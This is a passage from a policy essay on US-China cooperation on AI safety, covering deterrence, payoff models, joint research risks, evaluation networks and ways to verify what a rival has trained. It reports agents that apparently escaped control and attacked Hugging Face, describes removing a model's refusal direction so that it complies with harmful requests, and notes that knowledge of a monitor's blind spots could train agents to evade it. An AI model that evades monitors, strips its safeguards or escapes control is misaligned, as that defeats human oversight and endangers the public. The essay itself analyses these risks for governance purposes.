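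Rivals could also misread acts of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent this by making each side's readiness to attack well understood. But they also recommend attacks that leave few traces, and note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide them. A developer whose run failed for an ordinary reason might then blame a foreign government, a version of Xiao Qian's worry about telling malfunctions from attacks. Corrupting the weights of a system that nobody can explain could also make it harder to control.

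*The Manhattan Trap* warns that a race to superintelligence could trigger a war between the United States and its adversaries, particularly China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and would leave them unsure how the balance of power was shifting. Threats of sabotage might discourage an open bid for dominance, but they would do little to ease concerns about these dangers. Deterrence therefore seems more likely to give rivals a reason to talk than to make talks unnecessary.

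### What worries Beijing

Premise 4 requires both governments to see the danger. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI* that American safety experts too often assume that China shares their worries. Chinese leaders and company founders rarely describe AI as a threat to humanity's existence. American companies concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and many of their leaders think this process could soon accelerate beyond human control. Chinese companies work on it too, but they have less computing power and have progressed more slowly, so they believe the danger is a long way off. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers seem to agree.

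Chinese officials worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots giving forbidden answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, children's safety, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. Most of these problems arise within one country, and China does not need American help to regulate its own chatbots.

Chan sees limited signs of change on cyberattacks and runaway AI. Chinese officials warned the public about data leaks after many people downloaded an AI agent called OpenClaw. There was also concern about an American security company's experimental tool for rapidly taking over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. State media widely covered the July attack on Hugging Face, and a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration later cited the American breakouts when warning of "extreme loss of control".

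The change is real, but it may not produce the interest in restraint that premise 4 requires, because Chinese officials can conclude from these incidents that only American programmes are dangerous. Suppose both governments agreed that a fast American programme had a 0.2 chance of losing control and a fast Chinese one a 0.05 chance. With the same values for V, D and L, China would go fast whatever the United States did. The United States would then expect −25 from caution and −24 from speed, so it would go fast too, even though the two governments agreed about every fact.

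In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, published an article on the dangers of AI. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), Chen singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and argued that people "with ulterior motives" could use AI against China's political and ideological security. He also warned of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These are mostly fears about an adversary using AI that works as intended. In the model, they raise D, the loss from falling behind, and a higher D makes China more likely to follow a racing rival.

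Chinese research offers some evidence of growing concern. Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, counted roughly 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025. Catherine Thorbecke's Korea Times column, *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, reports this figure and Concordia's finding that Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems say to what they do. Part of the increase may reflect growth in AI research generally, and researchers' interests are only an indirect guide to the government's.

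Company practice has changed less. Concordia found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year, even though one set of results for one model would have been enough to count. The other five may have tested their models without publishing the results, but American officials have no way of knowing.

### The September call for a slowdown

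In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei, who had signed the statement, called for the slowdown to begin.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents that misbehaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the whole internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about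 controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. But he thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's essay called for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has since introduced, and did not propose to halt training. Companies in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible coordination with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company endorsed the essay within 48 hours.

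Amodei's essay asked the United States to preserve its lead by banning chip sales to China, withholding chipmaking equipment, cracking down on smuggling, and stopping Chinese companies from using data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

Beijing objected mainly to these demands and to the executive who made them, and did not deny that AI was dangerous. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to state media, argued that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked equally well on its own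 companies. But Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI, according to the Associated Press.

The US government was more dismissive of the danger itself. Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, and The New Indian Express reports that he described fear of AI as a "hoax". His adviser David Sacks said that China had already rejected a slowdown and that nobody could verify its compliance. The widest disagreement in September was therefore between American AI companies and their president. This complicates Chan's contrast between a worried America and a calmer China, because the US government publicly rated the danger lower than the people building the systems did.

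Public statements are imperfect evidence of what governments believe. A president may play down a risk to avoid weakening his position before a summit, and a foreign ministry may reject a proposal in public that its diplomats would discuss in private. Later that month Trump signed the Accord on internal controls and agreed with Xi to set up the incident channel. He evidently took some of the risk seriously, though neither step required American companies to give up any of their lead.

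The New Indian Express raises a different objection to Amodei's plan. It classifies the essay as a response to Subversion, because Amodei assumes that China will keep racing and wants export controls to stop it from catching up. According to the article, the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* implies that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and that cutting the laggard's chip supply does not end Subversion. Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data on incidents with Beijing.

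Export controls can delay a rival that ignores warnings about a shared risk, but they also make those warnings less believable to the people who most need persuading. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States use the threat of "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

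The two-state model supports their premise about China. In the model, mutual restraint is worth 0 to both states, but a freeze that locked China into second place would be worth less than 0 to China. When p is 0.2, racing alone is worth −10, so China would prefer to race against a careful America if the freeze were worth less than −10 to it. A deal has to leave the weaker side better off than breaking it would. Amodei's combination of a slowdown and a protected American lead makes that difficult.

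### Whether premises 3 and 4 hold

Premise 3, that the harm crosses borders, is sound for the risks that matter most to the argument. The agents in the July incidents attacked outsiders over the internet, and the same methods would have worked across a border. A pathogen designed with a model's help could also spread between countries. Nobody has seen harm on the scale that Amodei fears, so the size of L remains a matter of judgement. The premise fails for hallucinations, chatbot dependency and much of what Beijing regulates, and negotiators who include those problems under "shared risks" make the case for joint action look broader than it is.

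Premise 4, that the danger changes what rivals want, holds only in part. Officials in both countries now say that AI could escape human control, and China's concern has clearly grown. But each government speaks more often about the other's power than about its own accidents. Neither shows much sign of thinking that the risk of racing outweighs the value of a lead, and a general slowdown would require both to think this.

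Governments need much less agreement about the danger to adopt measures that would reduce a country's lead only slightly, such as a rule against testing hacking agents on the live internet. If V were 4 instead of 10, and D were 4 instead of 20, restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even for a government that put the risk at only 0.05.

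## What rivals can research and test together

American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI more than scientists from any other two countries, and some of that work concerns safety. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

Joint research can also strengthen a competitor. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train networks with far more layers, and developers in both countries built on the idea. A government that sees AI as ordinary science would welcome this, but one that sees it as a strategic technology will ask who else could use the results before it approves a joint project. Premise 5 requires that the answer be acceptable for at least some useful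 safety work.

### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could backfire. It could make AI more powerful everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help a country's rival more than the country itself, which mainly worries whichever country is ahead. It could expose secrets about other technology, since two governments that jointly studied how AI might attack power grids would have to describe their grids. It could also give a partner a way to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in shared software.

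The paper grades each risk for four kinds of technical work:

| | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Opens a way to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

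Protocols, meaning agreed procedures and standards, get the best grades because they mostly record what both sides already know. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident and what an incident report should contain. They could also set standards for guarding model weights without describing their own defences, much as countries already do for encryption. The remaining risk is that states will use standards bodies to favour their own companies. In the paper's example, Chinese companies pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and foreign companies in China then had to follow them. Such abuse is the exception, according to the paper.

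Verification tools confirm or refute a claim that one side has already made, so they need not reveal anything else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for instance, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Building the tools together is riskier than using them. Designing an on-chip monitor may require detailed knowledge of the partner's chips, and a partner could plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

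Infrastructure means shared computers and software. One partner could use a computing cluster intended for safety experiments to train a hacking model, although the others would have some chance of noticing. Sharing simple testing software is much less risky.

Testers who share evaluation techniques may help a rival improve its models, because finding out how much harm a model could do requires getting its best performance. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved models' results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. Tests of biological weapons knowledge pose a further problem because someone who knows about biological weapons has to write them. Tests for bias or false statements avoid both problems.

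None of the grades is worse than moderate, which is encouraging, but they are the researchers' judgements, and the paper does not compare them with the benefits. The missing comparison matters most for protocols, which are safe largely because they contain so little that is new. For example, a common definition of an incident would be useful, but nobody would learn from it how to control an agent.

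RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) nonetheless suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. According to the paper, the United States could learn from China in these discussions. All three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a scheme might work.

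MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would go further and have each government describe how it tests models before release, how it gets them to do what users intend, and how it keeps them inside safe environments. Neither side would have to give anything up in return. They would leave chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

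RAND's advice is reasonable if safety techniques are hard to separate from techniques that make AI more powerful. So it matters to the whole argument whether this is true of interpretability and control.

### Does understanding a model make it more powerful?

Bucknall and colleagues do not grade interpretability, so applying their four questions to it goes beyond their paper.

On the first question, interpretability has already advanced the frontier a little. RAND reports that in a few cases, discoveries about models' internals have inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI, producing systems that were more efficient but no safer. One example is H3, a 2022 design for handling long texts with less computation. Its designers took a small copying task from interpretability research, saw why existing efficient designs failed at it, and built one that succeeded. Efficiency is especially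 valuable to Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips because of American export controls.

Interpretability can also help developers improve their products by fixing faults. For example, Anthropic learned how to make a better chatbot by finding out why its model replied in Russian.

Such spillover can be very large. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the post-training method that rewards outputs people prefer, grew partly out of research on making AI follow human wishes. It helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. RAND adds that the technique works equally well for teaching a model Communist Party ideology or values that Americans would support. No interpretability research has yet had a comparable effect.

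Some American advocates of interpretability see it as a source of national advantage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* starts from a congressional commission's 2021 warning that leaders will not adopt AI systems that seem unreliable and operators will not use them. The memo argues that if Americans understood their models better, they could use them sooner in military, intelligence and industrial work. For example, engineers might be able to correct a model's outdated facts without damaging its other abilities, make it forget secrets it had memorised, and block prompts that get around its safeguards. Existing methods for editing models or making them forget information tend to make them worse at other things.

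The memo recommends that the government make interpretability a strategic research priority, sign research agreements with companies, and favour interpretable systems when it buys AI. It does not recommend secrecy, but if it is right about interpretability's military value, American officials have a reason to withhold the best methods from other countries.

That reason is weaker than it appears. An American commander who can trust an American system is no worse informed if Chinese engineers also understand their own system. The United States loses something only if the Chinese commander also becomes more willing to use AI, which could help or harm American security depending on whether the Chinese system deserves that trust. For now, both the advantage and the loss are mostly hypothetical, because the more elaborate tools helped so little in the trials by Zhong and colleagues.

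The second question is how much more a joint project would give a rival than it already has. Anthropic and OpenAI have published many of their interpretability methods, including the one that turns activations into sentences, so a Chinese laboratory can already read about them. Working together could teach it more, because papers seldom record all the settings that failed, and people who work side by side pass on knowledge they would never think to write down. RAND accepts some of the objection that China's researchers will discover most American secrets sooner or later anyway, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter if AI progress becomes much faster.

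Publication has also helped in the other direction. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Defenders used the published model without any arrangement between the two governments.

The third question is what a partner must disclose, and the answer depends on the model under study. Most of the tools need a model's activations, which researchers usually get by running the model from its weights. A company that shared the weights with a rival would therefore be handing over the model itself, and American companies are unwilling to share even much less than that with rivals. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it shared the model with selected organisations so that they could repair their software. According to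 MacCarthy and Schonander, the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

Open models avoid this problem. Almost all Chinese models are open, so American researchers can already examine them without asking, but Chinese researchers can't do the same with the leading American models. The open models are also capable enough to be worth studying. Xiao describes the shock in Silicon Valley at how close Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came to the American frontier. A joint project on such a model would expose almost nothing, though its findings might not apply to more capable private models.

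Interpretability research can also enable harm. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that 13 open chat models each represented refusal largely as a single direction in their activations. Removing that direction made the models comply with harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. Anyone with the weights can do this. The finding helps defenders by showing how shallow the safeguard was, but a joint programme would need a rule for handling such findings, such as warning developers before publishing.

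### Testing the guards

Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could jointly evaluate the monitoring and supervision systems used to control AI without the risks of evaluating models directly, such as helping a rival improve its AI.

Suppose researchers from both countries collect 1,000 records of an open model at work and hide 50 examples of misbehaviour among them. One monitor flags 40 of the 50 and raises 19 false alarms, while another flags 45 and raises 190. Both countries learn that the second monitor catches five more cases but raises ten times as many false alarms, and neither has to reveal anything about its best models. The researchers could repeat the test with different kinds of misbehaviour and in both languages.

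The risks increase when a test involves real defences. A partner that knows what a company's monitor misses could train an agent to get past it. A full account of how OpenAI's models escaped in July would help hackers until the weaknesses were fixed. Joint tests should therefore use monitors and environments that neither side relies on.

Better control can create a less direct risk. RAND compares sharing control methods to sharing seatbelts and brakes, which could encourage a driver to go faster. If Chinese agents became more reliable, China's armed forces might use them in roles they would never give an unreliable agent, and the American armed forces might do the same with American agents.

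### A lock for nuclear weapons

The usual precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962. Around the same time, the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union, because an accidental or unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

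In the 1990s China asked for help with similar locks, but the Clinton administration refused because it feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American warheads. After the September 11 attacks, the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear sites but withheld the locks. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that if Pakistan had more control over the launch of its weapons, it would keep them at a higher state of readiness, increasing the overall danger. Some Pakistanis suspected that American locks would contain a hidden off switch.

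Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studied these cases in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), emphasises the complexity of the technology. A country can share a simple device by describing the idea, but a complex one requires long contact between experts, who have to explain a great deal without giving away secrets. According to RAND, earlier contact between specialists helped the Americans and Soviets cooperate, and the lack of it impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour sharing. RAND concludes that the United States should get to know Chinese AI experts now, in case it needs to work with them later.

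Three cases are too few to establish whether complexity or lack of contact mattered more, especially since the Soviet Union received a simple lock early on, while China asked about a complex one three decades later. RAND's advice is still sensible, because meetings take few resources and rivals cannot build years of acquaintance during an emergency.

A lock on a bomb is only partly comparable to a technique that makes an AI agent follow instructions. The lock adds nothing to the bomb's explosive power, whereas the technique usually makes the agent more useful. The lock also addresses a different danger. It stops the wrong person from using a weapon that works as intended, which makes it similar to protecting model weights from theft. It does not address the danger of an agent ignoring its instructions, as OpenAI's did in July.

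The Soviet case does carry over in one respect, since the United States did not need to inspect Soviet weapons to benefit. Americans were safer if the Soviets fitted the locks and had lost very little if they did not. For the same reason, a government could publish a good method of halting runaway agents, and premise 6 would hardly matter.

The fear about Pakistan also applies here, and the two-state model from the discussion of shared risk shows when it is justified. As before, a lead is worth 10, falling behind is worth -20, and a disaster is worth -100 to each state. Suppose the United States is racing with a 5% risk of disaster and has a technique that would also cut China's risk to 5%.

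If China is already racing with a 20% risk of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 24%. Sharing the technique reduces it to 9.75%, so the American payoff improves from −24 to −9.75. But if China's risk is 30%, it holds back, because its payoff would be −33.5 from racing and −25 from caution. Sharing the technique raises China's payoff from racing to −9.75, so it races too, and the American payoff falls from 5 to −9.75.

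Helping a rival with safety is thus most useful when the rival will go ahead regardless. This fairly describes both countries' AI companies in 2026, so the Soviet case is the better guide for now.

### The network of institutes

Governments already have an organisation for testing AI together, but China and India do not belong to it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

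The members have run three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, they tested a model on two software platforms and recorded settings such as the maximum length of its answers. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that this let them discuss how differences in method affected the results. In the second, they tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

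The members published the third in July 2025. It was the largest and the first to focus on agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two parts, the first of which tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. Two models attempted tasks from a set of about 1,500 in nine languages, including Mandarin. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people who knew the languages checked those judgements.

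The agents did badly, passing about 40% of the tests in English and slightly fewer in other languages overall. In their best languages, one model passed about 57% and the other about 35%. In an earlier exercise on ordinary conversation, the highest pass rates were around 99%, although the models and topics were different. The judges were not very good either. They disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages.

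In the second part, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU tested two open models on hacking exercises, changing one setting at a time. Greater randomness in the output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the amount of text that an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), led to almost no more successes. Faults in the test computers occurred in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed, so the scores may have been too low.

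If an American and a Chinese institute tested the same model with different settings and got different scores, each might suspect the other of hiding something. The network has already found many of the innocent reasons scores can differ. It has also worked mostly with public tests and, when testing hacking, with open models, so a Chinese institute could have taken part without learning many secrets.

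The United States is a member of the network but is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. The network has therefore shown that friendly governments can test agents together, but not yet that the two leading AI powers can.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice, which is for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide covers choosing tests, making results comparable, and getting a model to show its full abilities. Canada's institute has separately recommended that evaluators be as open as possible but withhold dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons. A group that included China could adopt the same rule. The network has done little on explanation beyond recommending that testers record an agent's reasoning,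 which can reveal unsafe intentions even when the outcome is harmless. Its joint tests have not examined models' internals.

### Scientists, reports and the United Nations

American and Chinese experts meet more easily when they don't speak for their governments. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, senior scientists from China and Western countries sign joint statements in their own names. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September they called for research on verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they focused on keeping advanced AI under human control. The scientists have often been ahead of their governments, but they cannot bind those governments and do not run a laboratory together.

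The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda from an April 2025 conference. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities. The agenda divides AI safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. It also notes that competitors may gain from sharing some safety research even when they keep the rest to themselves. It is more useful than any communiqué as a list of possible joint projects, but it does not assign or fund them.

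Governments take part in the *International AI Safety Report* by nominating the experts who advise its writers. Bucknall and colleagues describe the 2024 interim version as the work of 30 countries, including the United States and China, together with the EU and the UN. China also backed the second full report, in February 2026, but the United States did not. The report reviews the evidence on interpretability and loss of control. Xiao suggests that the US and Chinese governments organise their own talks around its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, so that they would not have to argue about definitions.

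The UN set up something similar in August 2025, when the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and are to summarise the evidence on AI every year. The Assembly also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, and scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue's topics include human oversight, but neither body's remit covers military AI. The panel includes scientists from both the United States and China, but when the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against them.

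That vote fits an older disagreement about the UN's role in governing AI. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) found that American and Chinese policy statements differ over what that role should be. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, the American weapons laboratory that developed the permissive action link, and they recommend that such laboratories help host unofficial talks that include more technical experts.

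Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to talk directly, and that they need to be able to do so without worrying about future travel or academic exchanges. She recommends meeting online or in third countries. If RAND is right about the value of earlier contact, this decline in contact could do more lasting damage than a failed summit.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

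China now has its own AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by November and that China was the first of them to approve the agreement.

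WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, and most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. No G7 or EU country joined at the founding, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. Kenya is the only country on the membership list in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that also belongs to the network of institutes.

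WAICO's three priorities are to help members build AI capacity, to match countries that need the technology with those that can supply it, and to support the UN. RCC, a body for communications authorities in former Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards among its functions. Research on interpretability or control is not one of WAICO's priorities. At the first summit, in Beijing in November, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for fair access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Access is understandably more urgent than the risk of runaway agents for a country without a frontier laboratory.

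In November, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO, as UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports. The United States seems very unlikely to accept, because many people regard WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, the American initiative to protect supplies of chips and AI technology from China. The founding agreement allows non-members to attend as observers, which would be an easier first step. But American researchers wouldn't have much to observe until WAICO had technical staff and a safety programme.

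| Body | United States | China | Work on explanation or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Member | Absent | Joint tests of agents' behaviour |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Did not back the 2026 edition | Backed it | Reviews the evidence on both |
| Singapore Consensus | Individual researchers | Individual researchers | Research agenda that includes control |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Individual scientists | Individual scientists | Statements on human control |
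| UN panel | Voted against the members | Voted for them | Annual review of evidence |
| WAICO | Absent | Founder and host | Not among its priorities |

### How far premise 5 holds

Premise 5 holds for a modest but worthwhile range of work. The United States and China could agree on definitions and incident reports, compare monitors on open models, and study those models' internals with published methods. Neither country would have to show the other its best systems, and the likely spillover is small compared with what they already learn from each other's publications. The premise does not hold, at least for now, for joint tests on private frontier models or for detailed work on biological weapons or hacking. RAND's suggestion to avoid technical subjects is about right for these riskier projects but too cautious for the work on definitions, incident reports, and open models.

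The larger difficulty is that no existing body is set up to do the work. The bodies that include both countries produce statements and reviews, and the body that runs experiments does not include China. Xiao's proposal for a regular joint working group on evaluation methods would fill part of the gap. The group could start in Singapore, which belongs to the network of institutes and has already led a test of agents in Mandarin and English. A Chinese open model would be suitable for testing, and the network has already worked out many of the test settings.

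Even a successful project of this kind would reduce the danger only indirectly. Better monitors and common tests would help each country control its own AI agents if its companies chose to use these tools. But Washington could not use them to learn what a Chinese laboratory is training in private, nor could Beijing use them to check whether OpenAI has kept its promises since July.

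## Verifying what a rival has trained and run

Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, David Sacks explained on Fox News why he opposed an AI agreement with China. Sacks co-chairs President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the president's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" until May, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He contrasted AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," the Associated Press reported.

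As of 2026, countries have little ability to verify what AI systems a rival has trained and run. Satellite pictures of a Chinese data centre don't show what its chips are doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed the possible tools in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and found that most of them need years of research before anyone could use them.

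Sacks's remark is much weaker as a claim about what is possible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but still concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative inventions. According to the report, checking compliance with rules on data centres could become possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart add that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if both governments let them in.

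*Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post about how AI treaties might fail, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already carries out treaty-based inspections in China's civil nuclear sector. China therefore does not reject foreign inspectors on principle, but a civilian reactor holds fewer secrets than a leading AI laboratory. The post also expresses doubt that Chinese regulators are independent enough to enforce even national law consistently.

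### What a verifier would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each country would declare its large collections of AI chips and what it has used them for. A verifier, which could be the other government or an international body, would check that the declarations are true and complete. The paper considers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, which covers the training of frontier models but excludes small users. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also holds that developers' self-reports cannot replace outside checks.

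The verifier has to confirm that the declared training and use took place as described, account for all the work done in known data centres, and make sure there are no hidden ones. (Testing whether a declared model is safe is a separate problem.) A cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If the verifier would catch a false declaration 90% of the time, secret work in a known data centre 80% of the time, and a hidden data centre 20% of the time, the cheat will build a hidden data centre, and the verifier will catch it only 20% of the time.

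The verifier would check a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the declared training between them on trusted computers, and checks whether the result is close to the second checkpoint. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the developer has faked 50 of them. Repeating 60 stretches takes 6% of the original computation and has a probability of about 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%, of exposing at least one fake.

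A cleverer developer might join genuine stretches from two runs. That leaves a single false join, which 60 random checks would find only 6% of the time, so the verifier also needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every stretch. Baker and colleagues suggest putting the training data in a random order as well, so that nobody can arrange it to steer the weights towards a result prepared in advance. Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defences. Even when a developer is honest, repeating a run doesn't give exactly the same result, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. In some training experiments this variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

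### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in theory cover all the verifier's tasks.

The most direct evidence would come from the AI chips themselves. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software, and this software could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model. But an operator who broke the chip's security could produce false certificates. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. At least one of the United States and China would usually distrust the chip's maker too. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips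 at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Companies including Nvidia and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of these features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones would withstand attacks by a determined state.

Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. The verifier compares the sample with what the declared work should produce. Technicians could add taps to existing data centres, and both governments could examine a tap more easily than an AI chip because it is simpler. But a tap is useless if the operator encrypts the traffic and withholds the key. A tap far from the chips also misses much of the data they exchange, and manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware that connects the chips for taps to capture everything. Engineers are now testing taps on single racks of servers.

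Physical sensors measure a chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. If an operator declares that a data centre's chips were idle but the power meter shows heavy use, the declaration is incomplete. An operator might evade the sensors by working more efficiently than the verifier expects, or by running a declared job in fewer hours while imitating its usual pattern of power use. Electricity meters are ordinary equipment, but nobody has a complete method for inferring a chip's calculations from their readings. Precise coverage might also require a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

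Whistleblower programmes draw on what employees know. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people as contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini. Many others build the data centres and supply the parts. Baker and colleagues propose that laboratories regularly send their staff to an office guarded by the verifier, for visits of equal length, so that managers cannot tell who has reported something. A government could still give the secret work to a small, loyal and closely watched team, and such teams become more practical as AI takes over engineering work. However, whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and many regulators already run them.

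Interviews could expose what employees don't want to reveal. The verifier would ask them a narrow set of agreed questions and compare their answers with one another and with the declarations. Good liars with a rehearsed story might go undetected. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies gather evidence through informants, intercepted messages and hacking. This is the only layer of verification that works without the other side's consent, and both countries already use it. Counterintelligence can defeat it, and an agency may be unable to show its evidence to other governments without exposing a source. Hacking a laboratory for evidence might also look like preparation for the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

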